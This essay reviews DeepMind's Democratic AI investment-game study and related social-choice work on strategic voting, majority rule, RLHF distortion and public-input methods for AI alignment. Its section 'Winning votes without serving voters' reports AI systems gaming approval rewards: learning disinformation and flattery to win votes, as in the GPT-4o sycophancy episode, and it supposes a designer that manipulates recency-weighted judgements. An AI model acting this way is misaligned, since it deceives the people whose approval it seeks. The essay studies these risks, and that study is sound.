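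Players were unlikely to gain by voting against their own preference. They did not know how the policy worked, and there were 1,656 participants, exactly four for each of the 414 training groups, so it seems that nobody came back to play under a later version. One vote among 1,656 would also have had very little influence. HCRM was even less exposed to strategic voting, because its virtual voters followed a formula that the researchers had written. But its virtual players learned from people's contributions, so any strategic play in the pilot games could have become part of the model.

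People act differently when they know that an AI is learning from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, some supposedly from people and some from an AI.

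In the first experiment, the researchers told about half of the 213 participants (after exclusions) that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did. They could have done this to get better offers for themselves later, so in a second experiment the researchers told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as participants who expected to face the AI themselves.

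Participants received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them only 0.6 cents on average. Unlike the control groups, the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, so some of the effect may have come from feeling watched. Treiman and colleagues note that they don't know whether the finding extends to public goods games, which include the investment game.

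A follow-up, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports that participants kept up the changed behaviour in a later session, even after learning that their answers would no longer train an AI. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. They could have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting low offers and so teaching the AI to accept them too, but they tended to reject unfair offers.

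These experiments suggest that many players in the investment game might vote for what they thought was fair, instead of working out how to profit, if they knew their votes would train an AI. Their votes would then be a poorer guide to what they want for themselves, but possibly a better guide to what they value.

### Strategic feedback when training other AI systems

Chatbot developers face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains the system to produce the kind they prefer. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that labelers start to answer strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) raises the same concern about navigation apps such as Waze, which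 repeatedly collect feedback from drivers.

The behavioural evidence comes mostly from related settings. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment with a custom-built music player in which users changed their behaviour to influence later recommendations. Nearly half of the participants said they do this in everyday life. Some ignore things they like so that an app won't show them too many similar things.

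Theoretical work on this question is more developed. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers and two outputs. Ana cares only about one quality and Ben only about another (the names are added here). Output A scores 0.5 on both qualities. Output B scores 0.75 on Ana's and 0 on Ben's. If both labelers are honest, the total value is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system learns to produce A.

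Now suppose Ana labels as if she disliked Ben's quality as much as she likes her own. Output A then appears to be worth nothing to her, so its total falls to 0.5 and the system learns to produce B. Ana's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case under one existing training method. They also prove that, with *k* labelers, any fully strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, which is 10 per cent with ten labelers. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategy-proof training method would also provide a strategy-proof voting rule, so it must either follow one labeler's preferences or choose from a fixed pair of outputs. Following one labeler gives a terrible result when everyone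 else wants the opposite, as does choosing from a fixed pair when both outputs are nearly worthless.

One proposed compromise estimates how much weight each labeler puts on each quality, then takes the median weight for each quality, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If five labelers' weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the last labeler exaggerates and reports 50, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3.

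This method is only approximately strategy-proof, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeler provides more data. The proven upper bound on this gain roughly halves when each labeler provides four times as many labels. The method also loses accuracy because it uses the median, which can differ from the average that the system is meant to maximise. The upper bound on this error halves with four times as many labelers, but each of them must then provide about 16 times as many labels to keep the bound on estimation error from growing.

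The guarantee also requires that the system can adjust each quality independently of the others. Many conflicts over money do not meet this condition. If the qualities are the payouts to four players sharing a fixed fund, paying one player more means paying another less. The proof therefore does not cover a policy like HCRM, even with thousands of voters.

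## What does a majority count leave out?

A vote count shows which of two policies more players prefer, but not how much they prefer it, what happens to the losers, or whether a third policy would have beaten both.

### The case for majority rule

With only two options, majority rule has a strong justification. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

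- It always produces a result, either a winner or a tie.
- It treats all voters alike, so swapping two people's ballots changes nothing.
- It treats both options alike, so if all voters reversed their votes, the result would reverse too.
- It responds to every voter. If A is tied or ahead and one person moves towards A, then A wins.

Requiring a two-thirds majority to change a policy fails the third condition, because it favours the existing policy. Giving poorer players extra votes fails the second.

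Koster and colleagues add the practical argument that voting spares researchers from choosing the AI's goal. But May's proof assumes ballots on which people can only pick an option or say they are indifferent, and it doesn't show that these ballots collect the right information.

### Ten coins against three

Suppose a group with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 is choosing between an old policy and a new one. The table uses invented numbers to show how many coins each player would have after two rounds.

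| | Endowment over two rounds | Old policy | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head player | 20 | 24 | 14 | −10 |
| Each tail player | 8 | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| Whole group | 44 | 60 | 53 | −7 |

If all four players vote for the policy that earns them more, the new policy wins 3–1, although the head player loses ten coins and the others gain only three in total. This leaves the group seven coins poorer, which is also what a group in the investment game loses when its members contribute about 12 fewer coins.

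Whether this is a bad result depends on how much a coin is worth to each player. Each of the three tail players gains a quarter of their endowment for one round, and the head player loses a full one, so the total loss (1) is larger than the total gain (0.75). If the tail players received only 2 coins a round, the same one-coin gain would be worth half an endowment to each of them, and the total gain (1.5) would be larger than the loss (1).

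HCRM's training took some account of how strongly players felt, because its virtual voters were more likely to support a policy the more it paid them. If the changes in the table were all changes in payout, each tail player would have a 59 per cent chance of voting for the new policy, and the head player a 20 per cent chance. The new policy would get an average of 1.96 votes out of four and narrowly lose. But even if the head player lost 100 coins instead of ten, the new policy would lose only another 0.2 votes, because her chance of supporting it cannot fall below zero. When real people vote, a player who loses 100 coins gets one vote, as does a player who gains one coin.

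### How did the head players vote?

Tail players always outnumber the head player three to one, so they cast 75 per cent of the votes. HCRM never got more than 71 per cent in any condition, so its totals would be possible even if every head player had voted against it. Koster and colleagues chart head and tail players' votes separately, but don't print the numbers.

HCRM got 371 of 608 votes against the libertarian policy in unequal groups, but this total doesn't show how head and tail players split. Support among tail players could have been anywhere from 48 per cent, if all 152 head players voted for HCRM, to 81 per cent, if they all voted against it. Neither extreme is likely, and anyone could calculate the real split from the study's data, which are in DeepMind's public *hcmd dai* package.

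In unequal groups, the rational mechanism paid mainly the tail players, and it lost the vote after head players stopped contributing. This is some evidence that a policy is unlikely to win by exploiting the head player. Koster and colleagues conclude that people do not prefer a policy that serves only the poorer majority.

Exploiting the head player can backfire on the tail players. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, everyone contributes everything, and the tail players split the whole fund. Each tail player gets 11.7 coins, but only 6.4 once the head player stops contributing. If they returned her ten coins and she kept contributing, each would get 8.4, which is more than they get without her contribution.

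The votes are less reassuring than the calculation. In groups whose tail players had 2 or 4 coins, the rational mechanism got 136 of 292 votes. If all of these came from tail players, 62 per cent of tail players voted for it. It could therefore have lost in these groups because head players opposed it, despite majority support among tail players.

The head player was also unusually well protected, because the others needed her coins. In a group with endowments of 10, 10, 10 and 2, if a policy pays the poorest player nothing and she stops contributing, the other three can still earn 16 coins each. They would earn the same under the libertarian policy, so they lose nothing by neglecting her. None of the reported votes came from a group like this. The pilot data included 300 blocks with endowments of 10, 9, 8 and 3, but *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* reports no votes from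 them.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority", favouring the majority at a minority's expense. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the rich will outvote the poor, but it doesn't address the risk to a poor minority, or to one that differs from the majority in something other than wealth.

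Their suggested remedy is to add protections to the AI's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. The preprint mentions "hard or soft constraints", without recommending either. A hard constraint would rule out any policy that left a player below some minimum. A soft constraint would subtract a penalty, for example

score = votes − *λ* × coins by which players fall below the minimum.

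Researchers would have to choose the minimum and the size of the penalty, *λ*, and so make some of the judgements that voting was meant to avoid. Tacchetti and colleagues also accept that simple majority rule can disenfranchise people with legitimate minority views. They suggest choosing stakeholders carefully, using more sophisticated voting rules, or using machine learning to help select representatives without bias.

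### Winning only against the policies on the ballot

Sometimes no policy can beat all the others. Suppose three players divide six coins under one of three policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If everyone votes for whichever policy earns them more, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one. Any of the three can therefore win, depending on which rival the researcher pits it against.

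The same problem arises whenever four self-interested voters divide a fixed sum, because three of them can always gain by taking the fourth's share and splitting it. Such cycles are less likely in the investment game. The fund shrinks if the fourth player stops contributing, and the policies apply the same rule to everyone, so they cannot single out one player by name. Tail players with equal endowments who contribute similar amounts will also tend to rank the policies alike, and a cycle requires at least three different rankings.

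Koster and colleagues found no cycles in their simulated tournament, but it did not include HCRM or the rational mechanism. In the votes they reported from real people, HCRM was always one of the two policies, so nobody knows how people would choose between two of the others, such as the libertarian and liberal egalitarian policies. This could matter in the most unequal groups, where HCRM got 62 per cent of the votes against the libertarian policy but only 43.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. If most people in those groups preferred the libertarian policy to the liberal egalitarian one, the three policies would form a cycle. That preference seems unlikely, since the libertarian policy pays the poorer majority less when everyone contributes fully.

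The preprint describes choosing the rival policies as one way for people to keep control over the AI, but this also gives whoever chooses them a lot of influence over the result. A researcher who wanted an impressive win for HCRM could have left out the liberal egalitarian policy. Koster and colleagues instead sought out the strongest rival.

### Other ways to count

Several other rules use information that a majority vote leaves out. The table applies them to the earlier choice between the old and new policies, using the ballots described below.

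| Rule | Winner | What it has to measure | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | New, 3–1 | Which policy each player prefers | Lying doesn't help with two options |
| Ratings | Old, 25–18 | How strongly each player feels | Exaggerating |
| Approval | Old, 4–3 | Which policies each player accepts | Rejecting an acceptable policy |
| Buying votes | Old, 10–3 | How much each player will pay | Colluding or using several accounts |
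| Product of earnings | Old | Everyone's earnings | Hiding income |
| Lowest earnings | New, 13 to 12 | The poorest player's earnings | Hiding income |
| Majority vote with a floor | Old | Who would fall below the floor | Pushing for a convenient floor |

Suppose the head player rates the old policy 10 out of 10 and the new one 0, while each of the three tail players rates them 5 and 6. The old policy wins 25–18. But if just one tail player exaggerates and rates them 0 and 10, the new policy wins 22–20. If all three do, every rating is 0 or 10, and the ratings contain no more information than a majority vote.

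Under approval voting, people vote for every policy they find acceptable. If the three tail players care little about one coin, they might approve both policies, while the head player approves only the old one. The old policy would then win 4–3. If two of the tail players approved only the new policy, the new policy would win 3–2.

Another rule, quadratic voting, lets people buy votes, with each extra vote costing more than the last. One vote costs 1 penny, two cost 4 pence in total and ten cost 100 pence, so someone with ten times as much at stake has reason to buy about ten times as many votes. If each tail player buys one vote and the head player buys ten, the old policy wins 10–3. The tail players could agree to buy four each and win 12–10. The head player could halve her costs by buying five votes on each of two accounts, a serious weakness on websites where some people have several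 accounts. She can also afford to spend more because she has more coins.

Researchers could also skip the vote and score the players' earnings with a formula that gives more weight to the worst off. Multiplying the four players' earnings together does this, because an extra coin raises the product more when it goes to a poorer player. The old policy scores 41,472 and the new one 30,758. But if only the poorest player matters, the new policy wins, because she gets 13 coins instead of 12. The result therefore depends on how much extra weight somebody decides to give the worst off. A government using such a formula would also have to deal with people who hide their income, whereas the game's software records everyone's earnings.

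Finally, a group could hold a majority vote but exclude any policy that leaves someone with fewer coins than she received. The new policy leaves the head player with 14 of her 20 coins, so the group could not adopt it. A policy that left her with exactly 20 would be allowed, even though she would have four fewer than under the old policy. Members would then argue about where to set the minimum.

### The same problem in training chatbots

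*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Conitzer and others, applies these questions to training language models. It argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it.

Later work measured how much a system can lose by learning only from people's choices between pairs of answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, and some alternatives to it. The standard method fits a single scoring formula to everybody's choices, as if they all came from one "mythical user". Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as

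best achievable average benefit ÷ average benefit actually achieved,

in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the benefit they could have had.

They assume that people's choices follow the same kind of S-shaped curve as those of HCRM's virtual voters, with a steepness of *β* instead of 1.4. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and a higher *β* means that people choose more consistently.

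Suppose *β* is 5 and 20 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, the minority picks A about 99 per cent of the time and the majority about 38 per cent, so A wins about half of its comparisons overall. The choices alone make A look no better than the others, but its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

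More data of this kind would not help. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β* ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−*β*)) ÷ (1 − exp(−*β*)).

With *β* at 5, this is about 2.5, so people may get only about 40 per cent of the benefit they could have had. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. In the three-policy cycle above, it would use each policy a third of the time.

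The standard method can do much worse, partly because of which answers people compare. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Suppose this limit allows the model to give answers A and B but almost never a third answer, C, while most comparisons in the data involve C. Suppose also that *β* is 5, that 97 per cent of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, and that the other 3 per cent value only B, at 1. A's average benefit is about 0.19 and B's is 0.03. But B beats C in 3.6 per cent of comparisons, mostly because the 3 per cent almost always choose it, while A beats C in 3.2 per cent. The standard method therefore scores B higher and trains the model to produce it.

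Here a small minority gets the policy it wants, and the majority is worse off. The example also shows the risk of ranking two policies by how each does against the same rival. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of distortion can grow exponentially with *β*, and that it can be unlimited for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

These are worst cases, and real users' preferences may be less difficult. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply whose title calls the standard method "a decent utilitarian aligner". *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) derives bounds for cases where the benefit of each option is a weighted sum of its features. These bounds depend on the number of features, not on the number of voters or options.

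Researchers can also record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions and with enough data, researchers can then find the option with the highest average benefit. The method relies on people's tendency to choose faster when they have a strong preference. But a fast vote in the investment game could also come from someone who wasn't paying attention, and voters who knew about the method could adjust their timing.

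A high average can still hide a badly served minority. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning applies to the population as a whole, not to groups within it. The paper studies whether a chatbot that knows something about each user could provide the same guarantee to several groups at once. That would help when each user can get a different answer, but not when four players share one fund and must therefore share one policy.

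*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats maximising total benefit, preventing strategic voting and limiting harm as different goals for choosing from the same set of possible outcomes. The constraint suggested by Koster and colleagues would also change the training goal, and they would need more than better data to decide which goal to choose.

### Do the losers accept the result?

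A vote can also fail if the losers refuse to accept the result. Political scientists call this acceptance "losers' consent". The 2022 study could not measure it, because players answered the debriefing questions before they played under the chosen policy.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of increasing it with 181 people in the US, recruited through Prolific. Participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and strongly prioritising domestic applicants over foreign ones. However they voted, the software then told them that each decision had gone against them.

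The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 42 to 48 people. One group had a 45-minute voice interview with an AI about their lives and opinions, one explored a display of other people's views, one did both, and one did neither. The display showed each person's predicted support for the proposal and included recordings of them talking about relevant experiences. Participants who used it had to look at three people with low, medium and high support.

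Among people who had not had the interview, the display raised trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations (90 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) and understanding of how they were reached by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decisions rose by only 0.34, and the interval nearly reached zero (0.04 to 0.64). The display had no detectable effect on support for the proposals, so people seem to have become more willing to accept the decisions without changing their minds about the proposals.

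The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly increase their trust. It also made the display less effective, so that the display raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse when they lost. If that is right, asking people for their opinions before a vote could make losing harder to accept.

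Nobody had money at stake, and the decisions had no effect outside the study. All participants lost, so the experiment can't show whether the display closed a gap between winners and losers. People who saw the display also spent longer on the task and learned more about the other participants. The researchers did not compare the display with another activity of the same length.

The researchers had fixed the results in advance and chosen profiles for the display whose average support matched the announced decision. The higher trust therefore did not come from a fairer procedure either. In a follow-up interview, one participant who had not seen the display correctly suspected that the process was "rigged".

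## What does a won vote show about AI alignment?

Koster and colleagues call Democratic AI "a proof of concept for value-aligned policy innovation". A won vote shows that a policy is aligned only if four things are true. The table separates what the experiments support from what remains an assumption.

| Premise | What the experiments support | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| People vote for the policy they prefer | With two options, nobody gains by voting dishonestly | The presentation didn't sway the vote |
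| Their preferences in the game reflect values they hold outside it | Payouts don't fully explain why HCRM beat its strongest rivals | Values explain the rest |
| The majority's preference is the right standard | Nothing, because this is a moral claim | The whole premise |
| People would prefer the same policy in real use | New players also preferred HCRM, in the same game | Higher stakes, more time and a real setting wouldn't change the result |

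If all four are true, the policy is aligned with human values, or at least with the majority's.

The evidence most strongly supports the claim that people vote for what they prefer, although a player can prefer HCRM to its rival and still dislike both.

Koster and colleagues didn't measure the players' values outside the game or ask about their political views, so it's impossible to check whether people who chose HCRM over the libertarian policy also favour, say, higher taxes on the rich.

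No experiment could show that the majority's preference is the right standard. Researchers could ask players whether they accept majority rule, but they would already need a rule for combining the answers. Gabriel distinguishes aligning an AI with people's preferences from aligning it with their interests or with moral values. A majority can prefer a policy that is bad for its own members or unjust to others.

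### Would people still prefer the policy outside the game?

Players earned at most £8 for playing with three strangers for up to half an hour, and in the earlier example a tail player's vote was worth at most about eight pence. People might think harder, or more selfishly, about a policy that affected their rent.

The players also couldn't take their coins to another group. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and everyone contributes everything under the liberal egalitarian policy, which HCRM resembles. Each player gets 8.8 coins. If the head player could leave and form a group with three other head players, each of them would get 16, and the tail players she left behind would get only 6.4 each. Tail players might therefore stop voting for a policy they like now if head players could leave.

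One experiment that let people leave is more encouraging for HCRM. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players choose in every round between a group that could punish free riders and one that couldn't. Just over a third chose the group with punishment at first, but more than 90 per cent had joined it by the end of 30 rounds. Penalties for free riding can survive, then, when people are free to leave. But everyone in that game started with the same amount, so there were no rich players to drive away. The result also shows that an early vote can go the opposite way from a later one.

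Another difference is how people come to be rich or poor. The software assigned endowments at random, while many people believe they have earned what they own. This is true even of the endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, whose Gini coefficient of 0.38 Koster and colleagues compare to inequality in Russia. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) asked people to divide money with a stranger. Fewer than 20 per cent kept everything when the researchers had given them the money, compared with 70 per cent or more when they had earned it by answering test questions. A head player who had earned her ten coins might object more strongly to a policy that gives her no extra credit for contributing more coins.

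Economists have long argued about how well games predict behaviour elsewhere. Levitt and List (2007) argue that experiments can make people look more cooperative than they are, partly because participants know that someone is watching. Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012) found no cooperation among groups of anglers at a commercial fishing pond, even though each group earned more if its members caught fewer fish. Further tests ruled out the type of participant and the laboratory setting as explanations, and suggested that the activity itself was responsible.

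Short sessions can also give misleading results. Gneezy and List (2006) hired people to enter library data for $12 an hour and unexpectedly raised some workers' pay to $20. Those workers entered about a quarter more books in the first 90 minutes, but the difference then disappeared. A session of the investment game is much shorter than 90 minutes, so it would not show whether an effect fades in this way.

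Camerer (2015) replied to Levitt and List that studies which closely match a laboratory task to a real one mostly find similar behaviour in both. Benz and Meier (2008) compared students' donations in an experiment with their earlier donations to the same kind of fund at their university, and found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.4. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia, and found that groups with more members who cooperated in a game when others did had healthier forests.

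These links are real but often weak. Even a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation between people. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) reviewed earlier studies and found only about four in ten reported correlations between games and field behaviour were statistically significant.

Most of this research is about whether people who are generous in a game are generous elsewhere. The argument for HCRM instead requires that most people would rank two policies the same way in the game and in real life. That could happen even if everybody contributed less in real life, provided the winning policy's lead in the game was large enough. HCRM's lead over equal sharing might be large enough, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian policy in unequal groups is not.

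Tacchetti and colleagues describe further obstacles to real-world use. A model that imitates people can miss changes that occur only when many people act at once. Their example is the telephone, which spread much faster once enough people had one. For instance, virtual players trained on groups of four couldn't predict a wave of rich people moving away because their friends had. Models that infer people's motives also have trouble, because people rarely try strategies that would reveal what they would want in unfamiliar situations.

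Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that someone could train a program to disrupt a policy like this one, and that nothing guarantees the policy would withstand it. People are more likely to accept a policy they can understand, but the most capable networks are hard to interpret. Tacchetti and colleagues think this trade-off between capability and interpretability may be fundamental. They report that researchers in the field don't consider such policies ready for use, especially on sensitive matters such as redistributing wealth.

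Changing a real allocation rule can also take far longer than designing one. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States took 20 years to revise its system for allocating donated kidneys. After many rounds of objections and comments from patients, experts and advocates, the country adopted an algorithm that weighs ten variables. A vote after two ten-round games could replace only a small part of that process.

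### An aligned policy is not an aligned AI system

In the two most unequal conditions combined, the liberal egalitarian policy got 52.6 per cent of the votes against HCRM, a lead small enough to be due to chance. If that lead is real, then by the argument from votes the liberal egalitarian policy would be the aligned one in those conditions, even though it is a single line of arithmetic that people wrote. A won vote is evidence about a rule for paying people, regardless of who or what designed the rule.

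HCRM is also just a fixed rule by the time players encounter it. The researchers had already stopped training the network, which turns 12 numbers into four shares of the fund. It can't keep money for itself, contact the players or learn from them. Worries about misaligned AI are mostly about systems that can do such things.

During training, the policy designer was the system that pursued a goal. HCRM's wins show that a policy optimised on virtual players also won votes from real players in the same game. They don't show what the designer would do with a different goal, or with more tools or memory.

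There is direct evidence that the designer's results depend on how researchers set it up. When they changed the simulated players, the same training method produced the rational mechanism, which neglected the head player in unequal groups.

Giving the AI designer memory could also change the results. HCRM can't track an individual player's behavior over time, which Koster and colleagues consider a benefit for privacy. A designer with memory might learn to stop penalizing players who start contributing again, or to withhold money from a player because of what she did eight rounds earlier. The votes for HCRM don't show which is more likely.

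A won vote is a reason to keep the policy an AI designed, but not to give the AI control over policy, much as people liking a consultant's tax formula is not a reason to give the consultant control of the tax office.

### Winning votes without serving voters

An AI system rewarded for votes can earn them by giving people what they want, but it might also earn them by changing how people judge it. Suppose policy A pays a player 6 coins in each of ten rounds, for a total of 60. Policy B holds coins back early on, paying her 5 in each of the first seven rounds and 8 in each of the last three, for a total of 59. If she gives the last three rounds twice as much weight when she votes, A scores 78 and B scores 83, so she votes for B even though it paid her less.

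HCRM couldn't win votes by saving coins for later rounds, because it pays out the whole fund every round and its virtual voters weighted all ten rounds equally. The HCMD-zero project's voting model was more vulnerable to this tactic because it learned a separate weight for each round. If people's votes depended more on recent rounds, the model could have learned that, and a designer able to save coins could have exploited it.

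The risk is greater when the AI produces words. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, versions of Qwen and Llama, to write campaign messages from candidates' biographies. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty voters with different personalities, who each compared two messages and picked one. The researchers then trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In the version described below, the models also learned to predict the voters' comments.

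| | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with disinformation | Messages with populist rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

Disinformation rose by about a quarter in both models, for a gain of only three to five percentage points in wins. El and Zou report that such behaviour appeared even when they had told the models to stay truthful. (The paper's abstract sets Llama's gain in votes beside Qwen's increase in disinformation under a different training method, so the numbers in the table are a better guide.)

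No real voters read these messages; the researchers tested only Llama's sales pitches on people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. After training, Llama's social media posts became more popular with simulated readers, yet the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. The results show that training for approval can reward dishonesty, but they give no reliable estimate of how often it would do so with people.

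Something similar has happened with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

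Explaining the policies before the vote would improve the investment game by helping people make an informed choice. But if the AI wrote the explanation and its reward was the number of votes, training could favour a misleading one.

### Other ways of asking the public

Some of the researchers behind HCRM have also used predicted votes to help people agree on a written statement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of about five, people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings like votes in an election. People then rank several of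 the statements themselves, criticise the winner and rank revised versions.

In the main comparison, 75 groups each had one member who acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers adjusted for length. In three later groups of participants, between 64 and 68 per cent of preferences were for the revised statement over the original. Independent judges found the machine's statements clearer than the mediators', but found no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

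Tessler and colleagues (2026) also report that the machine at first represented majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but gave too much weight to the minority after the critiques. Some critics object to the goal itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, while Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data and counting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

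Another weakness is that people give up nothing by endorsing a statement. People who disagree about taxes can all endorse the statement that taxes should be fair.

Collective Constitutional AI asks people for general principles instead. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, developers train a language model to follow a written list of principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 US adults help write the list. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, casting 38,252 votes in all. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, which left 275, and sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. They scored each proposal by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

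score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Proposals needed a score of about 0.72 to get in. Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group (708 people) and 40 per cent of the smaller one (386 people) support a rule. About 76 per cent of everyone supports it, so it would easily win a majority vote, but it fails here because its score is only 0.38.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. That is partly right, because although the smaller group can block a rule, a minority spread across both groups can't. If 10 per cent of each group opposes a rule and everyone else supports it, the score is 0.81 and the rule gets in.

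Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their lists of principles. The model with the public's list showed less bias than the one with Anthropic's list in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about equally well on language and maths. Human raters noticed little difference between the two models in helpfulness or harmlessness.

The main question about validity is whether the public's principles control the model. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Huang's team also had to merge and reword proposals, and did not specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles. People may agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind but disagree about which should come first.

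The newest of these methods has AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026), a related project, explains the appeal. An AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested such agents with 746 people in three processes. Each process divided a budget among four AI safety priorities:

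- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the participant and then took her place in the debate.
- **Single AI:** one AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any debate.

Participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 with direct discussion, 6.9 with pluralistic agents and 6.1 with the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the questionnaire. The published effect sizes imply that the agents closed about 58 per cent of the gap when people compared the three processes directly, and 40 per cent in ratings given during the discussions.

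"Direct discussion" also meant talking to machines, so the study can't show how the agents compare with a debate among people. When asked which of the two they would prefer, participants were evenly split.

A person's influence can also depend on how she instructs her agent. In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's preferences if she had told her agent to write more or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A fair count of votes avoids these problems because arguing harder doesn't give anyone's ballot more weight.

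The table compares the methods with the investment game.

| | What people judge | Do they experience the consequences? | Can they explain what they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment game | A rule for dividing money | Yes, for small amounts | No |
| Habermas Machine | A written statement | No | Yes |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles for a chatbot | No | Yes, by proposing principles |
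| Pluralistic agents | A budget and the process behind it | No | Yes, partly through an agent |

The game's advantage is that it forces people to face a conflict. When one player gets more from the fund, another gets less, and players find out what a policy does to them before they vote. Early tests by Anthis and colleagues, which involved no real people, suggest that agreement on a text can hide conflicts that dividing money would reveal. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern groups of AI agents, the agents agreed on a written policy at the first opportunity, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets, where more for one priority meant less for another.

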